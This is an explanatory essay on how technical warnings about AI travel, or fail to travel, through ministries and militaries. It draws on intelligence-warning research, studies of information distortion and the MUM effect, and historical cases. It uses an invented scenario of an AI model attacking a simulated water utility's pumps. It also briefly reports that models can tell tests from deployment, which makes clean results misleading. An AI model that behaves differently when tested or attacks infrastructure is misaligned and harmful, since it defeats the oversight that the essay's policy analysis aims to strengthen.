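# How expert warnings about AI become decisions, or fail to, in military and government hierarchies

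## What has to happen between a technical warning and a government decision?

A technical warning is a claim by specialists that a system could cause serious harm, made so that someone will act on it. Engineers have given such warnings about dams and reactors, doctors about epidemics, and computer scientists now give them about artificial intelligence. The people best able to judge these claims seldom have the authority to act on them. That authority lies with a principal, such as a minister, commander or president, who can seldom judge the claim without help. Section heads, lawyers, private secretaries, staff officers and briefers stand between the experts and the principal, and any of them may pass the claim on, change it or let it drop.

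Most research on how warnings lead to decisions concerns surprise attack, war and mass atrocity, so it applies to AI partly by analogy. Meyer, De Franco and Otto, who studied warnings about violent conflict abroad, ask why policymakers notice and largely accept some warnings but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. They treat this as a problem of persuasion, so they examine both those who give warnings and those who receive them.

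### One warning in six steps

In an invented case, an engineer testing an unreleased AI model watches it break into the control system of a simulated water utility and shut off the pumps, using ordinary software tools and no human help. A minister could ask the developer to hold the release, or have an agency alert the utilities. A commander could keep the model off a military network. Before any of this happens, someone has to notice the danger, state it as a claim, find an entry point into government and get the claim passed upward. The minister or commander then has to understand it, and someone with the legal power has to act. The people involved differ from country to country, but these are the typical roles.

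| Step | In a ministry | In a defence department |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A tester at a government institute, or an employee of the developer | A test engineer in a programme office, or an intelligence analyst |
| State the claim | The tester and her team lead | The engineer or analyst, and a superior who approves the wording |
| Find an entry point | The policy desk for AI, a chief scientific adviser, or whoever reads the public inbox | The next superior in the chain of command, or an intelligence watch |
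| Pass it upward | Head of unit, director, deputy secretary, the minister's private office | Commanders at each level, their staffs, the principal's executive officer |
| Understand | The minister | The commander or the defence secretary |
| Act | The minister, or a regulator with the legal power | The commander with authority over the system or network |

Meyer and Otto's *How to warn* (2016) distinguishes warnings from signs and indications. The engineer's test log is only a sign. It becomes a warning when she tells somebody what the model did, how often and with how much help, whether a real utility resembles the simulated one, and how soon someone would have to act. She can get any of these judgements wrong. Meyer and Otto criticise research on conflict prevention for overemphasising political will and treating the warning itself as unproblematic. PeaceLab's *Warning about conflicts and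 pandemics* (2020), a commentary from the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, similarly argues that expert warners need to do better, as well as the leaders who were widely blamed at the time.

A warning needs an entry point into the organization it is meant for. In September 2015 an FBI agent called the Democratic National Committee to report that Russian hackers were in its network, and the operator transferred him to a general help desk (Ikani 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). In the Australian Medicare portal case of 2026, the entry point was a public inbox.

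Passing the claim upward involves more people than any other step, and the difference between line and staff officials matters here. Line officials, such as a general, the colonels under her and the captains under them, give orders and answer for the results. They form the chain of command, which carries orders down and reports up. Staff officials gather information, plan and advise for a line official, and have no authority of their own over the units below. American joint headquarters number their staff sections, so J-2 is intelligence and J-3 is operations. The distinction is less sharp in ministries, but a chief scientific adviser is staff in this sense and the head of a directorate is line. The engineer's finding may go up through commanders, each of whom decides whether it is worth a superior's time, or across to a staff section that the senior official listens to.

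Either way, somebody will usually turn the warning into a paper, which then goes through staffing, where the offices concerned comment on it and consent to it before it reaches the principal. For the water pumps, those offices might be the lawyers, the industry division, the cyber security agency and the department that looks after water. Officials have decent reasons for consulting them, since the lawyer knows whether the minister has any power to hold a release and the industry division knows what a mistaken hold would cost. But the paper can stop at any of these offices, which Ikani calls veto points, and its wording may get shorter and softer as it passes through them.

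The last people to handle a warning before the principal, such as a private secretary, an executive officer or a briefer, control what reaches the principal. They can block a warning, but they can also be the best people to deliver it.

Proctor wrote the monograph *The Warning Renaissance* (2024) as a research fellow at the US National Intelligence University. He observes that briefers decide what to tell a senior official and what to stress, and that they usually know the official's priorities better than the analyst does. Someone with a warning may do better to pass it to a person the official already trusts than to deliver it in person.

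Ikani sets four conditions for a proper warning. Decision-makers must receive it before it is too late to do much good, be receptive to it, understand the particular outcome it concerns, and know that they are responsible for considering a response. With AI, the fourth condition can easily go unmet, because the ministers for technology, water and security can all fully understand an engineer's warning and each assume that another minister is responsible.

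Officials may also suspect the warner's motives. University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* points out that a warning transfers some responsibility to people who may never have asked for it, and who may see it as a way of deflecting blame. This suspicion is sometimes justified. Proctor writes that when analysts add warning language to a closing paragraph, they are usually trying more to protect themselves from later accusations than to warn anyone. Even when a warning is sincere and leaders understand it, they often do nothing.

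### Warning, advice and forecast

The philosopher Searle sorted speech acts by their purpose. A statement commits the speaker to the truth of something, while advice, like an order, a request or a plea, is meant to get the hearer to do something. By this test, "the model shut off the pumps" is a statement and "hold the release" is advice. A warning doesn't fit neatly into either class, because its content is true or false but it is also meant to influence what the hearer does.

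Western intelligence services have a rule that analysts do not recommend policy. Yet the dominant view in the literature, Proctor finds, is that a warning succeeds only if it persuades someone to take preventive action, which in effect makes the analyst an advocate for action. Proctor sets a lower minimum. A successful warning prompts a distinct decision, which may be to do nothing, and the warner does not recommend the outcome. He also repeats a retort attributed to Henry Kissinger, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me," which expresses the objection that a low standard lets warners off too easily.

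The lower bar seems about right for a technical expert. The engineer knows what the model did to the pumps, but she does not know the consequences of delaying the release or what else the minister has to protect. If she writes "hold the release", she gives every office in the staffing round something to dispute besides her finding. Still, her choice of which finding to press already favors action, so she can never fully separate reporting from recommending.

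A forecast also differs from a warning because it states what will probably happen, whereas Proctor wants warners to think about what is possible. Even an unlikely harm can deserve a warning. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise has probability p. By expected cost, the precaution is worth taking when pL > C, or p > C/L. If the loss would be a hundred times the cost, any probability above 1 percent is enough, so a forecaster who thinks the harm improbable and a warner who wants preparations may agree on every fact.

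Proctor concedes that there will always be more threats than resources to deal with them, and he asks warning staff to keep ranking the threats. It is hard to see how anyone could do that without asking how likely each threat is. An official who asks an engineer for a probability is therefore asking a fair question, even if the engineer can give only a rough answer.

### Grades instead of success or failure

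Ikani grades warnings on three separate dimensions, objecting that inquiries after a disaster tend to find that the warning failed without showing where. The analytical dimension covers whether people understood the threat accurately and in time. The process dimension covers whether the warning reached those able to act. The political dimension covers whether decision-makers took the warning seriously and judged it on its substance, even if they then dismissed it. In the water pump case, noticing the danger and stating the claim fall under analysis, the entry point and the passage upward fall under process, and understanding and action fall mostly under politics. Each dimension gets one of five grades: full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure or complete failure.

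| Case, as Ikani grades it | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| The EU before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

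The American and European rows show why it helps to identify where a warning failed. US agencies knew of the Russian intrusion in 2015 and attributed it correctly, but more than a year passed before the warnings reached senior people in the party and the White House. EU warnings about Crimea reached the right forum, but other governments discounted them because they saw the Polish and Swedish ministers who gave them as hawks on Russia. A reformer who knew only that the warnings had failed might retrain the American analysts or build the EU a faster channel, and neither change would fix the actual problem.

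The dimensions also conflict with each other. Staff who rush a warning up the hierarchy leave less time to check it, and analysts who simplify a finding to make it more persuasive may make it less accurate.

Ikani's scheme describes each grade in words, without measurable thresholds, and the three sets of grades are only one scholar's reading of 23 public records and of secondary accounts. The grades also depend on which government received the warning. Ikani counts the American warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a full success because the Biden administration accepted it, although Russia still invaded. The French and German governments heard persistent American warnings and remained unconvinced. The scheme is harder to apply to AI warnings when the predicted harm doesn't occur. In all three graded cases it did, so everyone could see afterwards what the right analysis would have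 been. If the minister holds the release and nobody attacks a water utility, the engineer may have prevented a disaster or raised a false alarm, and nobody can tell which grade the analysis deserves.

### Four jobs that warning involves

Ikani grades a warning afterwards, while Proctor asks who should do what beforehand and divides the work into four functions. Exploratory warning means searching for threats that nobody has listed yet, for example by asking what AI models might do to utilities at all. It informs decisions about strategy and resources. Transition warning means tracking a listed threat as it moves from possible to probable, using indicators agreed in advance, such as how often each new model gets through to the simulated pumps. It supports decisions about when to start carrying out a plan. Dynamic warning provides exact information quickly during a crisis, such as which utility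 is threatened tonight and through which flaw. Explicit warning accompanies the other three and means putting the message persuasively to a particular person who has the authority to act.

In Proctor's view, no single office has to do all four, but an organisation should know who is responsible for each. The division is useful because explicit warning is easy to leave out. An institute can employ excellent testers and publish everything they find, yet have nobody whose job is to make sure a minister has understood it.

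In transition warning, testers who report every small change dull the minister's attention, but if they report only when a model crosses a set threshold, their long silence may suggest that nobody is watching. Proctor does not claim to resolve this dilemma. He derived the framework from the warning literature and consultations with practitioners, rather than from a comparison of organisations that use it with others that do not, so it is more useful as a checklist of duties than as evidence about what works.

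### What makes AI warnings hard to handle

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts guided, finds that AI developers hold critical information that policymakers lack. Companies can see their own training data, their in-house test results and the safety problems they ran into while building a model, but they leave much of this undisclosed. They also have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. Some of this secrecy is legitimate because it protects intellectual property and model security, but it means that company staff are often the ones who notice a problem. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Several jurisdictions have begun to introduce incident reporting and whistleblower protections, which may help, though Bengio and colleagues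 think these measures are too recent for anyone to know how useful they are.

Good access would not remove doubt about test results. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, and models can increasingly distinguish a test from real deployment, so a clean result may be falsely reassuring. Tests can also raise false alarms, because behaviour that researchers observe in an experiment may not occur outside it. An official who asks whether the simulated utility resembles a real one is therefore raising a recognised weakness of the method.

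Experts also disagree about major questions, including how fast AI will progress. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. A minister who wants a second opinion on the engineer's warning can easily find an expert who disagrees with it, but has little independent means of judging who is right.

Lack of precedent is another obstacle, because planners faced with an unfamiliar harm tend to prepare for the nearest familiar one. Ikani notes that before 2020 British planners rated the impact of pandemic influenza at five out of five and that of newly identified infectious diseases at three, and built their preparations around influenza. Officials who hear that a model can attack a water utility by itself may likewise treat it as ordinary hacking and rely on their existing plan, which may assume a human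 attacker who has to stop to sleep.

All of this takes time, and AI policy has little of it. The best systems improve significantly from month to month, so a paper that spends two months in staff review may describe a model that its developer has already replaced. Major legislation usually takes years. Proctor describes a general paradox in which early warnings leave room to act but are ambiguous, while those certain enough to move people tend to come when little room remains. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this the evidence dilemma. Acting too early can entrench a measure that does not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

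## Why does a message change as it moves up a hierarchy?

An official who passes on a warning nearly always passes on less than she received. Her superior hears from several people in her position and has no more time than they do, so they have to shorten what they send. If six officials in a row each forward half of what reaches them, the minister gets 1/64, or about 1.6 percent, of what the first official received. Reform cannot change this much, because no minister can read everything. But the part that reaches the minister may be the wrong part, or may no longer be true. Chance, honest inference, self-interest and embarrassment can all cause this, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

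### Errors that nobody intends

In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), the economist Gordon Tullock compared the way information moves through a bureaucracy to "whispering down the lane", the children's game in which each player whispers a sentence to the next. The economics website Econlib quotes his claim that error would grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain. A patient can hear a diagnosis directly from the doctor, as another Econlib article notes, but the head of a large organisation often hears from her own experts through several intermediaries.

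In the water pump case, suppose the engineer notes that the simulated utility had no manual override, which a real one might have. If each official who handles the paper keeps this caveat with probability r, independently of the others, it survives n transfers with probability rⁿ. With r = 0.8 and five transfers, that is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The minister would not see the caveat about two times in three, even though each official was likely to keep it.

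Sending the finding up k separate routes raises the chance that at least one copy arrives with its caveat to 1 − (1 − rⁿ)ᵏ. That is 55 percent for two routes and 70 percent for three, if the routes fail independently. The table also shows the chance if all the routes end with the same private secretary, and if each route has only two transfers.

| Routes | Five transfers, independent routes | Five transfers, same private secretary at the end | Two transfers, independent routes |
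|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 64% |
| 2 | 55% | 52% | 87% |
| 3 | 70% | 64% | 95% |

A caveat is more likely to get through on one route with two transfers than on two routes with five transfers each, so removing intermediaries can help more than adding a channel. If every route passes through the same private secretary, who keeps the caveat four times in five, its chance of getting through can't exceed 80 percent, however many routes there are.

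Real routes usually share more than a secretary. Both may start from the team lead's summary, so any caveat she dropped is missing from both. Staffing is meant to get the offices to agree on one text, which removes the differences that made a second route useful. If a caveat embarrasses everyone, everyone has a reason to delete it. If two routes always drop the same things, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 33 percent. The second route may even mislead, because a minister who hears the same conclusion from two offices can take it for confirmation when both are repeating one engineer.

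The value of 0.8 is only an illustration, but one experiment found a similar value. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015), people retold information about a chemical to one another. More was lost in the first retellings, but after that each piece of information had about a 0.2 chance of disappearing with each retelling.

### How conclusions lose their evidence

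A message can also change when every official reasons correctly, if one of them passes on a conclusion without the evidence behind it. James March and Herbert Simon called this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958).

Suppose the engineer logs that the model shut off the pumps in 9 of 30 runs, and that in 4 of those 9 it used a password the testers had left in a file. Her team lead writes that the model can disable a simulated water utility under some conditions. The policy desk writes that the model poses a risk to water utilities. Each sentence is a defensible reading of the one before, but a minister who sees only the last one can't recover the 9 in 30 or learn about the password. Another policy desk could have written from the same log that the model failed in most runs, and the minister could not have checked that either.

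March and Simon noticed that this gives influence to whoever draws the conclusion. Officials further up cannot examine the evidence, so they must decide how much to trust the person who did. The engineer's team lead may therefore influence the decision more than several people who outrank her.

Experts sometimes leave their uncertainty out of a warning before they send it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* reports that some think it wrong to be explicit about their doubts, because doing so would convey more precision than they have. The decision-maker must then guess how strong the evidence is. The engineer might reasonably hesitate to write "30 percent" after only 30 simulation runs, but if she writes "some risk" instead, the minister could take that to mean 2 percent or 80 percent.

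Extra routes don't help here if they all carry only the conclusion. It would help to keep a short statement of the evidence attached to the conclusion, such as "9 of 30 runs, simulation only, password available in 4". Even that takes space on a page, and somebody will want to use the space for something else. In a well-known case from 2003, a doubt got lost in the presentation of a slide on which engineers summarised the damage to the space shuttle Columbia. AI-written summaries can lose doubts in the same way.

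### What a subordinate stands to lose

Tullock also doubted that officials want to pass on their best information. He argued that their advancement depends on pleasing their superiors, who may be pleased by something other than the truth. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, contrasts his argument with a hopeful picture of government in which hundreds of thousands of intelligence staff gather information, each level discards what is unimportant, and the president receives a two-page memo containing the best of it. That picture depends on officials at every level having a reason to select what is true.

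The economist Anthony Downs built a general theory on a similar assumption, that officials act from self-interest at least part of the time. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964), a short summary of a book-length analysis, sorts officials by what they care about. Climbers want power, income and prestige. Conservers want to keep what they have, so they fear change. Zealots are loyal to a narrow policy, advocates to an organisation, and statesmen to society as a whole.

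These types would treat the engineer's finding differently. A climber whose director has praised the new model would probably tone it down. A conserver might ask for another round of tests, which would delay the matter without requiring him to deny anything. An advocate in the industry division would defend the division's programme and could sincerely believe the finding is exaggerated. A zealot for AI regulation would pass it on at once, perhaps without the caveat about the manual override.

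Downs expects the distortions to accumulate under many common conditions rather than cancel out. In a hierarchy with many levels, he writes, leaders at the top may get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to their own preconceptions. He also expects policy choices to take less account of uncertainty than they would if officials were unbiased, especially under time pressure. He presents these as hypotheses and offers no measurements in his paper. Whether the distortions accumulate must depend on who is in the chain, since a climber and a zealot would distort a message in opposite directions. Accumulation is most likely when everyone answers to the same superior and knows what that superior hopes to hear.

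An often-repeated example comes from the inquiry into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. According to *The MUM Effect*, a page by the consultancy The Decision Lab, engineers put the probability of engine failure between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, while the head of NASA put it at 1 in 100,000. The page suggests that each level probably made the figure a little more favourable before passing it up. That is possible, but the two numbers do not show it, because the managers may have made their own estimate by another method without receiving any figure from the engineers.

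Better evidence comes from studies that compare what subordinates know with what their superiors have heard. For *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962), William Read asked both members of 52 pairs of managers and immediate subordinates how serious the subordinate's various work problems were, and used their agreement as a measure of accurate communication. The more a subordinate wanted promotion, the less the two agreed. This relationship was weaker, but still present, when the subordinate trusted the superior. The correlation cannot prove that ambition caused subordinates to withhold problems, but it fits Downs's description of the climber.

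In *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Hierarchical Organizations* (1973), John Athanassiades likewise linked distortion to insecurity and the drive to get ahead. In *The Intentional Distortion of Information in Organizational Communication* (1978), Charles O'Reilly used laboratory and field data and found that people suppressed more information, especially unfavourable information, when they distrusted the recipient.

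Superiors' behavior can affect how much their subordinates distort messages. The Decision Lab's page describes a 1986 survey by Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani of more than 300 clerical and managerial employees from eight ranks of a public utility. Employees reported less distortion when they trusted their supervisor and found the supervisor's communication supportive, and more when their own role was unclear. The survey probably missed some distortion because it relied on employees to report their own, even though they were promised anonymity.

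Some information never enters the chain. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 34 of them (85 percent) recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Some feared retaliation or harm to a working relationship, and others thought that speaking up would change nothing. These 40 interviews can't give a rate for ministries or armies, where the pressures may also produce false reports. But a principal who has ignored earlier warnings, even for good reasons, may hear fewer of them, because subordinates who saw that happen may conclude that the next one isn't worth the trouble.

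### Reluctance to deliver bad news

People hold back bad news even when they have no career at stake. In an experiment Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published in 1970, participants who thought they were comparing deodorants learned that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home for either very good or very bad news. The experimenters left the room, and an actor playing Lester came in.

*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, describes an experiment in which 35 of 36 participants told a man named Lester that he had a phone message. Of those with good news, 82 percent also told him it was good, but only 26 percent of those with bad news told him it was bad, even after he asked whether they knew anything more about the call. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping "Mum about Undesirable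 Messages". An official does much the same when she tells the minister's office that "the test results may merit a conversation" without saying that the results are bad.

In a 1972 experiment, Tesser, Rosen and Conlee varied who could be told a piece of news. A participant sat in a waiting room with two actors, one of whom was expecting news. While both actors were out, a call came with the news, and then one of them returned. When the uninvolved actor returned, 85 percent of participants told him that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad. When the actor expecting the news returned, all of them passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. If the same holds in a ministry, colleagues down the corridor may know about the pumps well before the official who championed the model does.

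Psychologists disagree about why people hesitate to share bad news. Messengers may dread the other person's distress, or they may worry about how they will look. According to Dibble's *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (2008), most of the earlier experiments favour the second explanation. In one, by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson, participants gave people their test results. They were slower to give bad results than good ones only when they thought the test-taker could see them through a two-way mirror. The worry has some basis. According to research described in Warren's *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (2019), people like the bearers of bad news less, even when they aren't responsible for it.

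A field experiment fits this explanation less well, because people posting a stranger's card had no audience to impress. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes how researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. People who found them posted more cards with favourable messages than with unfavourable ones, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

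Dibble asked 165 participants to share a high or low score on a fake test with a friend or a stranger. Those with bad news waited longer to begin, and closeness made no clear difference. In recordings of the conversations, participants openly questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. An official who has to report an alarming AI evaluation can do the same by adding that simulations often mislead. She may well be right, but a minister would find it very hard to tell whether she seriously doubts the method or is being kind.

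In another experiment with 114 participants, Dibble added a middling score. Delay and reluctance rose steadily as the score fell from high to middling to low. So the difference in how people share good and bad news may come partly from eagerness to share good news.

A clear duty to deliver the news may weaken the effect. Head and colleagues gave 35 students the role of a middle manager and told them to pass a vice president's budget decisions to the supervisors below them by memo, by telephone or in person. The researchers had predicted that the students would distance themselves from bad news by writing memos, but the students most often chose to deliver it in person, especially when the vice president had refused pay rises. The students were reporting downward and had to deliver the news, so the result is weak evidence of how a nervous analyst would report to a minister. Still, it fits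 Fulk and Mani's finding that people distort information more when they are unsure of their role.

### When alarm grows

Warnings can also get stronger on the way up, although everything so far points to them getting weaker. Weenig, Groenenboom and Wilke (2001) point out in *Bad News Transmission as a Function of the Definitiveness of Consequences* that studies of rumour sometimes find people less reluctant to pass on bad news than the MUM experiments would suggest.

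Moussaïd and his colleagues observed how a message changed as it passed along 15 chains of German-speaking volunteers, with about ten people in each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, an antibacterial agent with disputed side effects. That person then discussed it freely with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations and counted the separate pieces of information in them.

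In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next position and three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which also reached the end. Messages from different chains also differed more as they were passed along. On average, 53 percent of the information in one chain's message was absent from another's at the first position, and 87 percent was absent by the tenth. One chain's messages ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests and another's on breast-feeding.

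Negative statements about triclosan outlasted positive ones. The researchers' fitted curves imply that about 24 percent of the original number of negative statements remained by the tenth position, but only about 11 percent of the positive ones. The message lost statements of both kinds but sounded more alarming. Most participants filtered it in this direction, though some did the reverse, and those who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to pass on a more negative version.

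Moussaïd and colleagues explain the drift by a simple loop, in which a message shifts the listener's opinion and the listener's opinion then shapes the next message. If α⁰ is the listener's initial view of the risk on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ is the share of negative statements among the positive and negative ones she hears, her new view is

α = α⁰ + s(σ − α⁰)

where s measures how far other people influence her. The experiment gave s = 0.45. Suppose that officials who start at 0.2, because they think AI risks exaggerated, receive a warning pitched at 0.8. The first official moves to 0.47. If she passes on a message that matches her new view, the second official, who also started at 0.2, reaches only 0.32, and the third reaches 0.25. If the officials instead start at 0.9 and receive a mild note pitched at 0.3, they reach 0.63, then 0.78, then 0.85. (The researchers' simulations change the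 message more gradually and with an element of chance, but chains of like-minded people drift toward their initial view there too.)

Whether a warning gets weaker or stronger as it moves up depends on what people in the chain already believed. Officials who regard AI warnings as hype will tend to understate them, and officials frightened by a recent incident will tend to exaggerate them. Either way, leaders can infer little about the strength of the engineer's evidence from the strength of the message they receive.

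The volunteers were strangers with nothing at stake, and they talked from memory. Officials have a written paper they can reread and a boss they may want to please, so nobody should expect the same rates of loss in a ministry. The direction in which messages change can also vary between experiments. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes networks of people who could send each other safe or danger signals. When disaster was coming, false reassurance spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds. If officials behave similarly, reassurance would have its greatest advantage before anyone has lived through the harm, as is the case with many of the dangers AI experts warn about.

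### The MAUD report of 1941

A warning can also reach one official intact and go no further. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of physicists advising the British government, concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. It estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Because Germany might be working on a bomb too, the finding was a warning as well as a proposal.

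The British sent the committee's papers to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American government's Uranium Committee, and heard almost nothing back. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist from the University of Birmingham, flew to the United States in late August, officially to discuss radar, but also to find out why. By his account, Briggs had locked the papers in a safe without showing them to the Uranium Committee.

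Oliphant told the committee's members bluntly that the subject was a bomb. He then went to California to see Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist he already knew, and Lawrence raised it with the senior scientists Arthur Compton and James Conant. On 9 October Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, presented the British findings to President Roosevelt, who told him to press ahead and find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost.

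Bush and Conant also learned of the MAUD findings by a route that did not depend on Oliphant, though the usual telling makes Briggs the only obstacle and Oliphant the man who got past him. An American physicist had attended a MAUD meeting in London in early July and reported to Bush, and Bush and Conant saw a draft of the findings that month. They were waiting for the official version, which reached them in early October, so it is hard to say how much time Oliphant saved. He clearly added pressure from people whose judgement Bush and Conant respected, when the two men knew the conclusion but had not yet committed themselves to it.

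Briggs's caution is easier to understand without hindsight. The papers were secret and came from a foreign government at war, while the United States was still at peace. The case is also famous because the bomb worked. Scientists with mistaken ideas must have gone around committee chairmen too, but historians have had little reason to write about them.

### The case for filtering, and ways around it

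Gatekeepers are necessary because some of the alarming claims that reach a ministry repeat each other, some are based on misread test results, and some belong to another department. Removing these gives the minister time to understand the rest. One of Downs's basic assumptions is that decision-makers can consider only so many issues at once and absorb only so much about each. He also defends inertia as a rational response to most proposals for change, because changing how a large organisation behaves takes so many resources.

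*Value of Middle Managers* (Honryo and Miura, 2023) presents a formal economic model of how a boss learns about a project. A subordinate knows how promising the project is and prepares a costly signal, such as a technical report. The boss can rely on a middle manager who reads the report but has a bias, or she can spend resources investigating for herself. A minister faces roughly this choice with the engineer's log. She could have an independent expert go through it line by line, but she could not do that for every log, so on most days she has to accept a summary from someone with interests of his own.

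When a summary isn't good enough, Downs recommends overlapping channels and ways to bypass the middle of the hierarchy. He concedes that both look inefficient, but argues that people at the top need them to check how much the official channel distorts messages. A second channel used for checking doesn't have to carry everything. For example, a minister could pick one paper at random each month and telephone the engineer behind it. She would learn how much her office usually removes, and the officials in between would have a reason to keep the caveats in because they would know she might call.

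Two of the "laws" in the same paper suggest how such arrangements go wrong. One is that any attempt to control a complex organisation tends to create another. An office set up to check what the ministry's divisions report will acquire its own layers, templates and views about what the minister wants to hear. The other is that requests for a free service rise until they exhaust the provider's capacity, and the provider then rations the service through delay or long forms. Using a direct line to a minister takes the sender almost no effort, so if anyone may use it, it will fill up, and someone will have to sort the messages before she sees them.

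Going around a superior can also hurt the person who does it. Oliphant could go around Briggs because he answered to nobody in Washington and had a friend in Berkeley whom others listened to. An engineer who goes over her director's head has to work with him afterwards, and if her finding turns out to be wrong, people will trust her next one less. The director also has a legitimate reason to see her message, since he may know of a flaw in the test that she has missed. Sending him a copy at the same time would let him point out the flaw without letting him stop the message.

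## What is lost when technical findings become a briefing?

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts told officials in Washington that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, the CIA panel that had approved the wording. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65–35 in favour of an attack. This startled the man, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

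The board members had agreed on a phrase but not on how likely an attack was. Vague wording gets through staffing more easily than clear wording because offices that put the chance at 20 percent and at 80 percent can both accept it. In a follow-up estimate the same year, analysts wrote that new developments gave "added emphasis" to the conclusion, although the board members had never shared one. The attack didn't come, but that can't show which of them was right, since an event with an 80 percent chance of happening may still not happen.

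### Tying words to numbers

Kent wanted analysts to choose from a few phrases with fixed meanings. "Probable" would mean 75 percent, give or take about 12, and "almost certain" would mean 93 percent, give or take about 6. Colleagues who resisted, whom he called "poets", thought such figures implied a precision that nobody had. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey on the wording of intelligence papers. It found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and its near equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

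Both the American and British governments now have scales of this kind. The American one is in the Director of National Intelligence's 2015 directive on analytic standards. The British one, the "probability yardstick", comes from the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA).

| American wording | Range | British wording | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
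| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The US and British scales for expressing probability in words don't quite match. A 42 percent chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and a minister would probably react quite differently to the two phrases.

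Writers also have to use the scale, and readers have to know it. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has an assessment team in the PHIA network, according to NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, but officials also write outside formal assessments. In December 2026 the centre's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, posted a public warning about new AI hacking results. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes him describing one thing the newest models might do as possible and "perhaps likely". "Likely" starts at 55 percent on the yardstick, but "possible" isn't on it, and readers can't tell how much "perhaps" lowers the probability.

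A committee that writes a scale of probability phrases may also choose ranges that don't match how people ordinarily use the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales from evidence about what people take each phrase to mean. Readers understood these better than the scales then in use at the US National Intelligence Council, UK Defence Intelligence and the UN's climate panel.

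Even a good scale of probability words may convey a probability less accurately than a plain number. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021), David Mandel and Daniel Irwin gave 1,202 people probabilities in words, in numbers or in both. People came closer to the intended meaning when they saw numbers, alone or alongside words, than when they saw only words. Adding words to the numbers brought no further benefit. An engineer who means 30 percent would therefore do best to write "30 percent" and can leave out "unlikely".

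### Likelihood and confidence

A probability doesn't show how good the evidence for it is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has just picked up a bent coin may both put the chance of heads at 50 percent, but only the first has much reason to stand by the figure. Intelligence analysts use "likelihood" for the chance of an event and "confidence" for the strength of the basis for that judgement.

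In the water pump case, the engineer's figure of 30 percent comes from only 30 runs, so a standard 95 percent interval for the true rate goes from about 17 to 48 percent. More runs would narrow the interval, but the larger doubt is whether a real utility resembles the simulated one. No interval computed from the test log can account for that doubt, however many runs the log contains.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, write that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to say what "confidence" means. They split it into how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ, and how much the judgement could change with new information. The last is the most useful to a minister choosing between acting today and waiting a month. If a month of tests could move the engineer's 30 percent to 5 or to 70, waiting might be worth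 the risk. If the doubt is about real utilities and nobody plans to examine one, the minister will know no more in a month.

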